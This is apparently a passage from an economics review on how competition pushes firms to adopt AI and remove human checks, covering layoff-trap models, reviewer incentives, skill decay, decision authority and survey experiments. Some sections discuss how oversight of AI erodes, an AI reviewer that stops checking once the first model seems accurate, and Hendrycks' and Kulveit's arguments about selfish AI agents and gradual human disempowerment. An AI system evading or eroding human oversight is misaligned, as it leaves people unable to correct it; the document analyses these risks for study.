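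A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the loss, because lower demand reduces the price that every firm receives. If seven firms share a $35 loss equally, the automating firm saves $70 and loses $5.

Suppose the cost of integrating AI rises steadily from almost nothing for the most suitable task to $100 for the least suitable. Each firm automates until the next task would cost $65 to integrate, which happens at 65% of tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. If *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of firms, and *k* the rate at which integration costs rise, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the best share for all firms together is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

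The gap is largest in fragmented industries because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. With the same numbers, a monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, each of two firms 52.5%, and each of a very large number of firms nearly 70%. If integration cost nothing and the saving per task were smaller than the lost sales, competing firms would face a prisoner's dilemma as long as there were enough of them, and they would automate everything and earn less than if none had automated.

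Firms in this model do not imitate one another. A rival's automation lowers a firm's profit but doesn't change how much the firm should automate, just as Birch's choice didn't change Alder's in the prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that the whole industry is heading for a loss doesn't change that choice either. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm also expects to win market share by producing more than its rivals, and these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

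Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task because it changes the decision to automate, which causes the problem. With seven firms, the right tax is $30, the loss a firm imposes on its six rivals by automating a task. The gain from automating then falls to 70 − 30 − 5, or $35, and firms stop at 35%. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would change how much firms and workers have, but not whether automating the next task is profitable. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits would narrow the gap but not close it. A voluntary agreement would need every firm to join, and rivals cannot easily check how much a firm has automated, whereas a tax authority can demand the firm's payroll records.

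Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss a serious weakness in the argument. Part of the income that workers lose goes to owners, who save more of it than workers would. In an economy without frictions, interest rates would fall until other people borrowed and spent those savings, and total demand would recover. The lost demand is a real waste only if something prevents this, such as interest rates that are already near zero or laid-off workers who cannot borrow. The assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products is also unrealistic for a narrow industry such as Alder's. The model fits a large group of consumer industries better. Layoffs have not yet reached the scale the model would require, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present it as identifying a vulnerability.

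### AI that earns nothing but is costly to abandon

Investment managers might gain nothing from AI and still be worse off if they gave it up. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems trained on similar data tend to find the same mispriced assets. When many institutions trade on the same finding, the price corrects and the profit disappears. With the numbers the paper chooses, a profitable pattern loses half its value in about 18 months when 70% of institutions use AI, and in about 58 months when none do.

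Each institution then decides whether to adopt AI by adding up three things:

gain from adopting = AI's extra return − cost of AI + *γ*(*φ* − *d*)

The last term is a career concern, the manager's fear of standing out. It grows with *φ*, the share of institutions using AI. *γ* is the strength of this fear, and *d* is a benchmark such as the usual adoption rate among an institution's peers. Meng and Chen call the result a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. AI's return only just covers its cost, but an institution that abandons it suffers a loss, either because its managers' reputations are damaged or because its analysis is slower than its rivals'.

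In this model, career concerns matter more than the race for returns. AI's extra return shrinks as more institutions adopt it. If only returns mattered, adoption would therefore be a strategic substitute, meaning that each institution's adoption makes it less attractive to the others, and it would eventually stop spreading. Only managers' career concerns make adoption more attractive as others adopt, and the trap is an equilibrium only if those concerns are strong enough. The trap would be weaker if clients judged managers by their returns after costs and didn't mind an unusual method.

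Meng and Chen also conclude that institutions as a group gain nothing from AI, which doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions. They let costs differ between institutions, so if the return only just covers the cost for the last institution to adopt, those with lower costs should still profit. They also report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but these are simulated portfolios calibrated to real filings, so they show that the model can produce such a trend, not that AI caused one.

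Adoption in this model means using AI to forecast returns and construct portfolios. Meng and Chen note that some AI-driven funds still place their trades by hand. An institution could therefore be in a Red Queen equilibrium even if a person approved every trade.

### When every firm has an AI strategist

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* describes how pressure from rivals could fade once AI agents make the decisions, though one might expect it to grow. In its model, every firm in a market has an AI agent that chooses the firm's business model from a huge but finite list, and the firm always follows the choice. The agent predicts the results of each option, picks the best, and learns from what happens, but it never sees what the other options would have brought.

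Eventually the market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent chooses the option it predicts will be best, and its predictions about the options it uses are almost exactly right. Its predictions about untried options can stay wrong forever because it never sees how those options perform.

In the paper's example, two firms sell the same product, which costs $10 a unit to make. The price is $100 minus the total number of units they produce. If both produce 22.5 units, each earns about 1,013. A firm that raised its output to 30 would earn 1,125 while the other's profit fell to 844, and if both did so, each would earn 900. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so well-informed rivals who met once would both choose 30. But the agents start with mistaken beliefs. Each expects about 837 from producing 22.5 units and only 778 from producing 30, so both choose 22.5. The good results confirm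 that choice, and neither agent discovers that it could have earned more at the other's expense. (The example also adds random noise to prices, which doesn't change the outcome.)

High profits are possible in this equilibrium but not guaranteed. If both agents had started slightly more optimistic about producing 30 units, they would have chosen it, earned about 900 each, and had no reason to try anything else. In general, firms stop trying new business models long before they run out of them.

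Managers in this model keep one important power. They can add a new business model to the agent's list, which restarts the agent's learning and may lead to something better. But they have little reason to do this when profits are already high, so human control can fall out of use even without pressure from competitors. The model assumes that all firms have delegated their strategy, so it cannot explain why they did. The paper also reports no known case of a firm using AI as a strategist from start to finish.

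### What the models leave out

None of these models lets a firm decide separately whether to use AI and whether to give it authority. In the trading model, a firm that uses AI must also give it authority, because no person could approve trades that take a fraction of a second. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, either a worker or a machine does each task, so the model doesn't include workers who check the machines.

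Letting lenders in the model choose whether to keep human approval after adopting AI could change the conclusions. Suppose that software would cut Alder's response time from two days to twenty minutes with an officer's approval, or to two minutes without it. Competition from Birch might force Alder to buy the software, but Alder can still keep its officer if few borrowers care about the last eighteen minutes. The pressure on human control comes only from the extra profit a lender makes by removing the officer once it has adopted AI. That profit depends partly on what human review costs and how many errors it catches.

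*The AI Layoff Trap* and the payoff tables for Alder and Birch both assume identical firms, and that assumption matters too. Suppose Alder had unusually good officers, so that replacing them would cost it $5 million a year instead of $2 million. In the prisoner's dilemma it would earn $5 million by following Birch and $6 million by keeping its officers, so it would keep them even while losing customers to Birch. Biais and colleagues let institutions differ in size, and Meng and Chen let them differ in costs, so both models can explain why some firms adopt and others don't.

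Repeated competition could also make restraint easier. Alder could keep its officers as long as Birch kept its own, and automate if Birch did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that firms cannot easily undo investments in automation, and that cheating is hard to detect among many firms. Their reply is persuasive for a market of thousands of call centres, but less so for two lenders in one city that can watch each other's response times.

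### Telling a trap from ordinary competition

Competition often makes firms do things they would rather avoid, such as cutting prices, so lower profits do not prove that firms are in a harmful trap. In the prisoner's dilemma, automation reduces the two lenders' combined profit by $4 million a year. The city still gains overall if borrowers value the faster answers at $6 million, as in ordinary useful competition, but it loses if they value them at $1 million. To tell which case applies, a researcher would have to measure the benefit to borrowers, any harm to people whom the software wrongly refuses, and the effect on officers who lose their jobs.

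Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, reasoning that cost-saving technology should normally raise profits. This is a weak test by itself. Competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, and an ordinary recession also brings both layoffs and falling profits.

Researchers could learn more by measuring how much a firm gains from automating when few of its rivals have done so and when most have. If it gains in both cases but all firms earn less once everyone automates, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it loses when few rivals have automated but gains when most have, they are in a coordination game. These gains are difficult to measure because adoption and profits affect each other. Biais and colleagues point out a similar problem in studying fast trading and call for natural experiments, in which an outside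 event changes adoption. For example, a regulator might allow automated approval in one state a year before it is allowed in a neighbouring state.

Researchers could also ask firms whether they would support a rule binding them all. Both lenders in the prisoner's dilemma should want a rule requiring an officer's approval, since it would restore their $10 million. But lenders might also support the rule to protect themselves from useful competition, so their support would mean little without evidence about borrowers.

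For human control in particular, the comparison has to be between lenders that use the same software with and without an officer's approval.

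## When a human check costs more than it adds

Suppose Alder now runs the same lending software as Birch and has one question left: whether an officer should still check each decision before it takes effect. The check is worth keeping if the errors it catches would cost more than the officer's time, the delay, and the correct decisions she wrongly overturns. Let *p* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, *o* the share of correct decisions that she overturns, *L* the cost of a wrong decision, *w* the cost of her time per case and *d* the cost of the delay. Alder gains from the check when

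*p* × *c* × *L* > *w* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *o* × *L*.

### The break-even error rate

Say a wrong decision costs $1,000, whoever makes it. The officer catches 60% of the software's errors, overturns 1% of its correct decisions, and costs $8 a case. For now, assume the delay costs nothing.

| Software's error rate | Saved by catching errors | Lost by overturning correct decisions | Officer's time | Net result per case |
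|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30.00 | $9.50 | $8.00 | $12.50 gain |
| 2.95% | $17.70 | $9.70 | $8.00 | About zero |
| 1% | $6.00 | $9.90 | $8.00 | $11.90 loss |

The officer is equally skilled in every row. Her check loses its value only because the software makes fewer errors for her to find, while she has just as many chances to spoil a good decision. If the software's error rate is below about 1.6%, Alder would lose money on the check even if she worked for free.

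This calculation doesn't include Birch. With software that errs 1% of the time, Alder would drop the check even if it were the only lender in the city. Competition affects the calculation mainly through *d*, because a delay is expensive only if applicants can get a faster answer elsewhere.

Alder could also check only some files. Suppose the software can mark a tenth of applications as doubtful, and it errs on 7% of those but only 0.33% of the rest, so its overall error rate is still 1%. Checking every file loses $11.90 per case, but checking only the doubtful ones gains $24.70 per file checked. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring suggests that firms similarly automate the decisions that AI is confident about and send the harder ones to people. Alder would then automate 90% of its decisions and have an officer check the other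 10%.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach a similar result for whole tasks. Their model adds the risks of unreliability, legal trouble and reputational damage to the direct cost of using AI, then assigns each task to the person or the AI, whichever costs less. The two share a single task only if their costs are equal or a rule requires a minimum human share. An organization with varied tasks can still use both people and AI.

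### Rare disasters and harm to outsiders

An average error cost can hide a few very expensive errors. Suppose one error in a hundred is a refusal that leads to a $300,000 discrimination settlement, while the others still cost $1,000 each. The average error now costs $3,990. If the officer catches 60% of both kinds, her check gains about $6 a case at a 1% error rate instead of losing $11.90.

That assumes she spots disasters as well as she spots ordinary mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how organizations can govern AI output, cites research in which human inspectors missed rare targets disproportionately often. If the officer catches only 20% of the refusals that lead to settlements, the check loses about $6 a case again. The size of a possible disaster therefore justifies keeping a reviewer only if she can recognize the cases that would lead to it.

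Alder may also not know that these errors exist. They occur in one case in 10,000, so a lender with 2,000 applications a year would see one about every five years. A one-year trial would probably show the software doing better without the officer, and its figures would be accurate for the applications it covered.

Borrowers bear some of the losses from a lender's mistakes. Suppose the software errs 2% of the time, and each bad loan costs Alder $1,000 and the borrower $2,000 through repossession and a ruined credit record. Alder loses $5.80 a case by keeping the human check, but the city as a whole gains $18.20 a case, provided that wrongly overturned decisions harm only Alder. If Alder had to compensate borrowers in full, it would also gain $18.20 a case by keeping the check.

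In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They argue that the cost of automating work keeps falling, but the cost of verifying it can fall only so far because people have limited time to check it. Firms then find it profitable to use unverified AI work, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. The authors propose remedies including liability rules that make firms pay for rare, severe losses. Such rules could preserve human checks in a competitive market without requiring them.

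### Paying people to stay alert

The $8 in the example assumes that the officer really checks each file. Alder cannot see how closely she reads. If it pays her for correct outcomes instead, she can earn nearly all the money by approving everything, because the software is nearly always right. Keeping people vigilant therefore costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

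Suppose a careful check catches 60% of errors and takes effort that the officer values at 60 cents. If we ignore mistaken overrides, a bonus for each correct final decision makes the effort worthwhile for the officer only if the bonus is at least $1 divided by the error rate. That is $20 at an error rate of 5%, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. Alder would have to pay the bonus on almost every file, including those the officer never changed.

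*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. The cost of more elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy, such as spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers, also grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

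The minimum cost that Yin and colleagues derive grows without limit as the error rate *p* falls, but it can grow slowly. For elaborate payment schemes and a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles this minimum, whereas it multiplies the minimum for proportional pay by a hundred. So the theorem doesn't rule out an elaborate scheme that stays affordable at realistic error rates.

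The result also depends on the assumption that pay never falls below zero. If Alder could fine the officer $1,000 for each error she missed, she would have reason to check even at a 0.1% error rate, and a careful officer would pay an average of only 40 cents a file in fines. Few employees would accept such a contract, but a professional who can lose her licence over a serious mistake faces a similar threat.

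As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer shows the reviewer a wrong answer on a small random share of files and pays a bonus if she corrects it. With planted errors in 5% of files, a $20 bonus for each correction would keep Alder's officer checking. The bonuses would cost about 60 cents a file on average, however rarely the software itself failed. To create the errors, employers can alter the AI's output or reuse its past mistakes. Past mistakes look more natural, but the employer needs a supply of them.

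This is a convincing answer to the problem of pay, with two reservations. First, in their tests on survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues assumed that workers respond to incentives exactly as the theory predicts, so the reported savings of 70% to 80% may not carry over to real reviewers. Second, planted errors only make the officer attentive, which doesn't help if an attentive officer still costs more than she saves, as she does at a 1% error rate in the table.

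According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing this paradox may rely entirely on AI, but it may also delay adopting better AI or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The last two options could put the firm at a disadvantage if its rivals use the better system.

Checking may also stop abruptly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which an arbitrarily small difference in workers' ability to verify AI output can separate those who check it from those who delegate. AI reviewers can switch just as sharply. In a test reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed another model's drafts and could look up any number of nine lines. It looked up all nine or none in 96% of reviews, switching from none to all between error rates of 2% and 5%. Partial checks would have been useful,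 since one lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts and three caught 48%. Alder could therefore replace its officer with a second AI and still end up with a reviewer that checks nothing once the first AI becomes accurate enough.

### Keeping the skill to step in

Even an attentive loan officer may lose the ability to judge loans if she seldom judges one herself. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much work to leave to AI, knowing that the decision will change its workers' skill. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) uses that paper's account of learning to calculate how much work people must do themselves to maintain their skill.

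Let *h* be the share of cases that people work through, as opposed to approving the AI's answer, and *π* the share of cases in which the AI fails. The model treats failures as the only cases that teach anything. Skill therefore grows in proportion to *φπh*, where *φ* is the rate of learning, and shrinks in proportion to *γ*(1 − *h*), where *γ* is the rate of forgetting. It holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

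*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

If *φ* is ten times *γ*, people must work through 67% of cases when the AI fails 5% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, estimates the share at 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, based on his estimates that the AI fails 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. A hospital that followed this rule would lose most of the time AI could save.

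These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. Bauer also considers the possibility that people learn something from checking a correct answer. If they learn half as much as they do from a failure, the figure for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. The required share still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn exactly as much from a correct answer as from a failure.

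There is some evidence that skills fade with AI use. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they performed without AI, the share in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline.

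When a reviewer loses skill, the software must make more errors before her check is worth its cost. If Alder's officer comes to catch 40% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even error rate rises from 2.95% to 4.4%. Alder's check could then fail to cover its cost partly because earlier automation made the officer worse at it.

The formula gives the amount of practice people need, not the amount a firm would choose to pay for. As failures become rarer, the firm needs its human fallback less often and has less reason to maintain it. Singh and colleagues also find that competition could help, because employers who cannot outbid each other on wages may compete for staff by offering work that builds skill. If workers respond strongly enough to such offers, firms may keep people more involved than they otherwise would, especially workers whose skill is already close to the AI's.

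### When the reviewer is slower than the market

Planted errors and regular practice can help an officer check well, but they also take time. Suppose her approval delays each loan by two days, and 4% of applicants, each worth $300 in profit, go elsewhere in the meantime. The delay costs Alder $12 a case, almost as much as the $12.50 the check gains at a 5% error rate. If Birch also took two days, most of those applicants would stay, and the check would be worth keeping.

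Competition therefore makes some human checks impractical even when they improve decisions. If cases are waiting in a queue, Alder can hire more officers to work through them. But extra staff don't help if one careful reading takes ten minutes and the opportunity lasts ten seconds. A person can still set limits in advance or stop the system afterwards, but by the time they approved a decision, the opportunity would have passed.

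### Why people may keep authority over better software

The officer's effort may depend on whether she is in charge, as well as on her pay. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to a firm with an AI and a human employee. The AI identifies the firm's best option with probability *E*. The employee can also investigate, but doing so takes effort, and she may prefer an option other than the firm's best. Whoever has authority makes the decision, and accepts the other's suggestion only if their own search finds nothing.

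Suppose the best decision is worth $1,000 to Alder, and the software finds it in 60% of cases. The option the officer prefers is worth $900 to Alder, and she values it five times as highly as the software's choice. If the software is in charge, her work matters only in the 40% of cases where the software finds nothing. In a simple version of the model, she investigates 40% of all cases, and Alder earns an average of $744 a case. If she is in charge, investigating also lets her replace the software's choice with her own, so she investigates 88% of cases and Alder's average rises to $864.

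This makes it harder to judge whether the software outperforms the officer. A trial with the software in charge would show it reaching a useful answer in 60% of cases and the officer in only 40%. Alder might conclude that the software should keep its authority, even though the officer did so little partly because she had no authority. A fair trial would have to compare this arrangement with one where the officer is in charge, including how hard people work in each.

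In the same example, AI can reduce profit. With no software to fall back on, the officer would investigate every case, and Alder would earn $900. Susan Athey describes the general trade-off in a 2020 Stanford HAI article, *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*. She says people with authority have more reason to pay attention, so a firm may do better to leave them in charge even if the AI could make the better decision. In the model, a firm may even choose an AI whose suggestions its employees dislike, so that they work harder to avoid those suggestions.

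However, the case for human authority weakens as AI improves. Alder does better with the software in charge once it finds the best decision in about 89% of cases. More generally, Athey and colleagues show that AI should have authority whenever the employee's preferred option gives the firm a share of the best possible value no greater than *E*, which is always true if the AI is perfect. Until AI is perfect, keeping people in charge can be the most profitable choice, and competition would favour the firms that do so.

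### The argument that firms with human control lose out

Some researchers expect competition to favour AI authority in the long run. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI agents will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He also argues that selection will favour selfish agents. He expects people to check AI carefully at first, then drop the checks after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. He writes that companies and countries that resist this "will simply be outcompeted".

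Hendrycks applies the three conditions to AI agents. Applied to the organizations that use them, the argument needs five premises:

1. Organizations differ in how much authority they give AI.
2. These differences last, or spread through copying.
3. Organizations that give AI more authority perform better.
4. Their advantage is large enough to make the others shrink or close.
5. Nobody changes the rules before this happens.

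The first two are easy to accept. Alder and Birch already differ, and either could keep its policy for years or copy the other's. The claim that handing over authority improves performance is much less certain, because it depends on the error rates, costs and incentives described above. Hendrycks supports it by pointing to AI's speed, low cost and ability to learn. He also cites the history of AI, in which developers gave up transparent, rule-based programs for systems that work better but are harder to understand. That history shows developers trading control for performance when they design AI, but it is weaker evidence that a lender would profit from removing its loan officers.

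Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to society. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work and participation. If AI replaces that work, people lose wages, the power to strike and some of their influence as taxpayers. Companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, because people could lose control of their institutions without any AI trying to seize power. In a milder version, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that shape the economy. In the worst version, they cannot afford basic resources such as land and energy.

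### What could slow or stop selection

Firms often survive for years with worse methods than their rivals. If automated lenders' business grows 5% a year faster than everyone else's, their market share takes about 90 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If it grows 50% a year faster, the same change takes about 11 years. Hendrycks replies that selection depends on the number of generations, and that AI systems can pass through many generations quickly. This is a good answer for AI systems, which a company can replace overnight, but it is less convincing for the companies themselves, whose customers, contracts and savings change slowly. Copying could speed up the change, but managers would then be choosing to hand over authority before selection forced them to.

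Selection is also weak where organizations face little competition. A welfare office doesn't close because another city's office decides faster, and a monopoly can afford an unnecessary reviewer. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that no institution is fully protected, because economic pressure spreads to politics. They add that employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. These pressures could weaken a protected market over time, but the result would depend on political decisions as well as efficiency.

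Owners may also value human control enough to pay for it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Alder earned $6 million a year if it kept its officers after Birch automated and $8 million if it automated too. A family that owned Alder could accept the lower profit indefinitely. Shareholders who want the highest return might not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to move their money to AI-driven businesses that can expand more cheaply. A profitable lender that needs no outside capital could therefore keep its officers much longer than one that must borrow to grow.

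People might also keep a role in decisions by adding something that AI lacks. Hendrycks accepts that a mixed group of people and AIs may decide better at first, because its members make different mistakes. Once AI is superior in every cognitive respect, he expects people to make the group worse, much as toddlers would make a jury of adults worse. The comparison works if everyone has an equal vote, but a loan officer can help without one by stepping in only where she has information that the software lacks, such as a local employer's plan to close. This reason for keeping her disappears if the software eventually has that information too and judges it better.

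Voters could require all lenders to keep an officer, which would remove Birch's advantage over Alder. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented coordination could stop selection. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage it, because the companies that benefit would resist and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Their objection is strongest late in the process, because voters still have most of the power that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose while governments depend on taxes on wages and companies need workers.

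## Experiments that told firms what their competitors were doing

Selection affects even firms that ignore their rivals, but imitation requires managers to notice what rivals are doing and change their plans in response. Economists have tested whether managers do this by telling randomly chosen firms how many of their competitors had adopted AI.

### How random information reveals a response

Researchers first ask managers to guess what share of similar firms have adopted a technology, then tell half of them the real figure. They then ask all the managers what share of those rivals will adopt it in the next year or two, and what their own firm plans to do. Because the managers who see the figure are chosen at random, any difference in plans between the two groups that is too large to be luck must come from seeing it.

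That comparison gives the effect of hearing a number, but estimating the effect of expecting more rivals to adopt takes one more step. Suppose that many lenders guess that 20% of their rivals have automated, when the real share is 50%. Those who aren't told the real share expect 30% of rivals to be automated in two years, and 43% of these lenders plan to automate. Those who are told expect 40%, and 50% of them plan to automate. The information raises expectations by 10 points and plans by 7, so each extra point of expected adoption raises planned adoption by 0.7 points. Lenders who guessed correctly should hardly react, and those who guessed too high should scale back. Researchers combine all these cases into a single estimate of this slope.

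The division is valid only if the figure affects managers' plans solely by changing what they expect rivals to do. That is doubtful, because a manager who hears that half the industry has bought a technology may also conclude that it works. The slope also describes mostly firms that were badly mistaken and then changed their minds.

### Italian firms planned more robots, but not clearly more AI

Cullen and colleagues ran their experiment within the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the key questions. Managers guessed what share of firms of their size and sector used robots, AI or both. Among uninformed firms, the average guess was about 13%, which was 24.6 percentage points too low, and 93% of these firms guessed at least 2.5 points too low.

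The "real" figure came from the previous year's survey, and other surveys give very different numbers. The Bank of Italy's survey found that about 28% of firms used AI in 2025, while an EU survey that includes smaller firms found 8.2% in Italy, so managers may have been less mistaken than they appear. This doesn't undermine the experiment, which depends on how firms reacted to the number they were given.

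When managers heard that roughly 38% of their rivals had already adopted or were about to, the share they expected to adopt by 2027 rose from 19.3% to 27.4%. Cullen and colleagues estimate that managers put about a quarter of the weight on the new information and the rest on their own guess.

The share of firms planning to use robots by 2027 rose by 6.7 percentage points, from 37.6% to 44.3%. Among the firms that had most underestimated their rivals' adoption, it rose by 11.2 points. Each extra point of expected rival adoption raised a firm's chance of planning to use robots by 0.704 points.

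The share of firms planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 percentage points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but chance could easily explain either change. The estimates are imprecise, and effects of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI remain plausible, so the effect on predictive AI could be as large as the one on robots.

When Cullen and colleagues led randomly chosen firms to expect more rivals to adopt AI, they found no clear effect on those firms' own AI plans. Yet among the uninformed firms, those that expected more rivals to adopt were also more likely to plan to use AI. A researcher who had only the uninformed firms' answers might have concluded that rivals drive AI adoption, which is the problem Manski described.

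Most managers in the experiment filled in the questionnaire themselves, so they could correct their guess after seeing the real figure, and some did. Cullen and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's original guess from characteristics such as its sales and current technology. This makes the slope less precise but doesn't affect the 6.7-point difference, which was calculated without the guesses.

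### Across the EU, firms responded to rivals at home

*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in a European Central Bank survey in late 2025. The experiment covered 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries, more than half of them with fewer than 15 employees. This time the information was only about AI. Informed firms were told what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. Managers had underestimated the domestic share by an average of 14 percentage points and the foreign share by 7.

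Informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their total investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the other firms. This increase of about a fifth is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Every informed firm heard both the domestic and the foreign figure, but Baumann and colleagues could separate their effects because managers made different mistakes about each. A manager who had guessed correctly about domestic firms but too low about foreign firms learned something new only about the foreign ones. Each extra percentage point of expected domestic adoption raised the share of investment that a firm planned to put into AI by 0.570 percentage points. At that rate, a manager who came to expect 10 more of every 100 domestic rivals to invest in AI would raise planned AI spending from about 8% of investment to about 14%. Expecting more foreign firms to invest had no significant effect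 (the estimate was −0.224).

Managers who thought that firms in the three large economies were investing heavily in AI also expected more investment at home, as though their own country would partly catch up. Managers also tended to assume that the large economies were ahead, even in countries where more firms had invested in AI than the average for those three.

### What German firms did a year later

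The Italian and EU results concern what firms planned to do. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) followed German firms for a year and could observe what they did. The trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), set out a plan for about 6,000 firms in three groups. One would receive no information, another would hear about studies in which generative AI greatly improved productivity, and the third would learn how many firms in its industry had adopted AI.

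After receiving the information, managers raised their estimates of how much AI could improve productivity, though they were no more certain of them. These changes in belief led to more AI adoption a year later in firms where the survey respondent had a strong say in company decisions. Focusing on those firms makes sense because a manager without influence cannot act on a new belief, but the result may overstate the effect on firms in general.

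News about competitors also affected prices and expectations. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, as one would expect if they had realized that their advantage was smaller than they thought. In the same position, Birch might offer cheaper loans without automating anything further. Firms that had not adopted AI became more optimistic about their business, which suggests that they took the news more as a sign that AI would help them too than as a reason to fear falling behind.

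Firms don't always feel threatened when their rivals improve. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Abebe and others on competition and investment in management training, in which Ethiopian firms did not feel threatened by competition. Management training is very different from AI, so the result is weak evidence about Alder, but it is a reason not to assume that the competitive motive is present in every market.

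### Why AI plans moved in one study and not the other

The Italian and EU experiments asked different questions about AI, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Cullen and colleagues asked whether a firm planned to use AI at all, while the main result from Baumann and colleagues concerns how much a firm planned to spend on it. About three quarters of the firms in the EU study already expected to spend something, so they could raise their budgets but could not go from planning no AI use to planning some.

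Baumann and colleagues also estimated the effect on whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all. The table shows the change in each plan, in points, for every extra point of adoption that firms expected among their rivals, or among domestic rivals in the EU study. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Plan | Italy | Twelve EU countries |
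|---|---|---|
| Use or invest in AI at all | 0.02 for predictive AI (−0.46 to 0.50); 0.07 for generative AI (−0.39 to 0.52) | 0.54 (−0.22 to 1.31) |
| Share of investment going to AI | Not measured | 0.57 (0.24 to 0.90) |
| Use robots | 0.70 (0.31 to 1.10) | Not measured |

Neither study found a significant effect on whether firms would use or invest in AI at all, and their ranges overlap widely, so the results are compatible. News about rivals may lead firms that already want AI to spend more on it but persuade few others to start.

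The information also differed. An Italian food manufacturer with 50 or more employees heard that 58% of similar firms used robots or AI, but not which of the two. It might reasonably have assumed that most of those firms used robots, and planned accordingly. Cullen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Italian firms mostly used AI experimentally, so managers may have felt less urgency to match it. They also note that about half of the uninformed firms already planned to use AI, but this left plenty of room for an increase.

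### Learning or fear of falling behind

Both research teams tried to separate the learning motive from the competitive motive by comparing markets. A monopolist could learn from other firms' choices but would have no rival to fear. If fear of rivals affects firms' decisions, firms should respond more strongly in less concentrated markets, where sales are spread across many competitors.

| Response to one extra point of expected adoption | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
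|---|---|---|
| Italy: chance of planning to use robots | 0.567 | 0.734 |
| Twelve EU countries: share of investment going to AI | 0.803 | 0.418 |

The Italian figures point towards learning and the EU figures towards competition, but neither difference is reliable. Each is smaller than its standard error, so chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

The EU comparison has another weakness. For every 10 points by which firms had underestimated domestic rivals, the information raised the planned AI share by about 1.4 points in both more and less concentrated markets. It raised expectations by 3.3 points in more concentrated markets but by only 1.7 points in less concentrated ones. The slope is the change in planned share divided by the change in expectations, so it is larger in less concentrated markets. But the 1.7-point estimate is imprecise, and Baumann and colleagues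 warn against relying on the result.

Concentration is also a poor measure of rivalry. If Alder and Birch were the only two lenders in a city, their market would be highly concentrated, yet each would watch the other closely and lose customers to it. In a market of a thousand small lenders, one more automated competitor might hardly affect the rest.

The two studies' results are more consistent with each other on firm size. Among Italian firms, the slope was 0.929 for those with small market shares and 0.358 for those with large shares. In the EU study, it was 0.835 for firms with lower sales and 0.430 for the rest. These differences are also uncertain, and either motive could explain them. A small firm may be more exposed to competition, or it may know less about AI and have more to learn from others.

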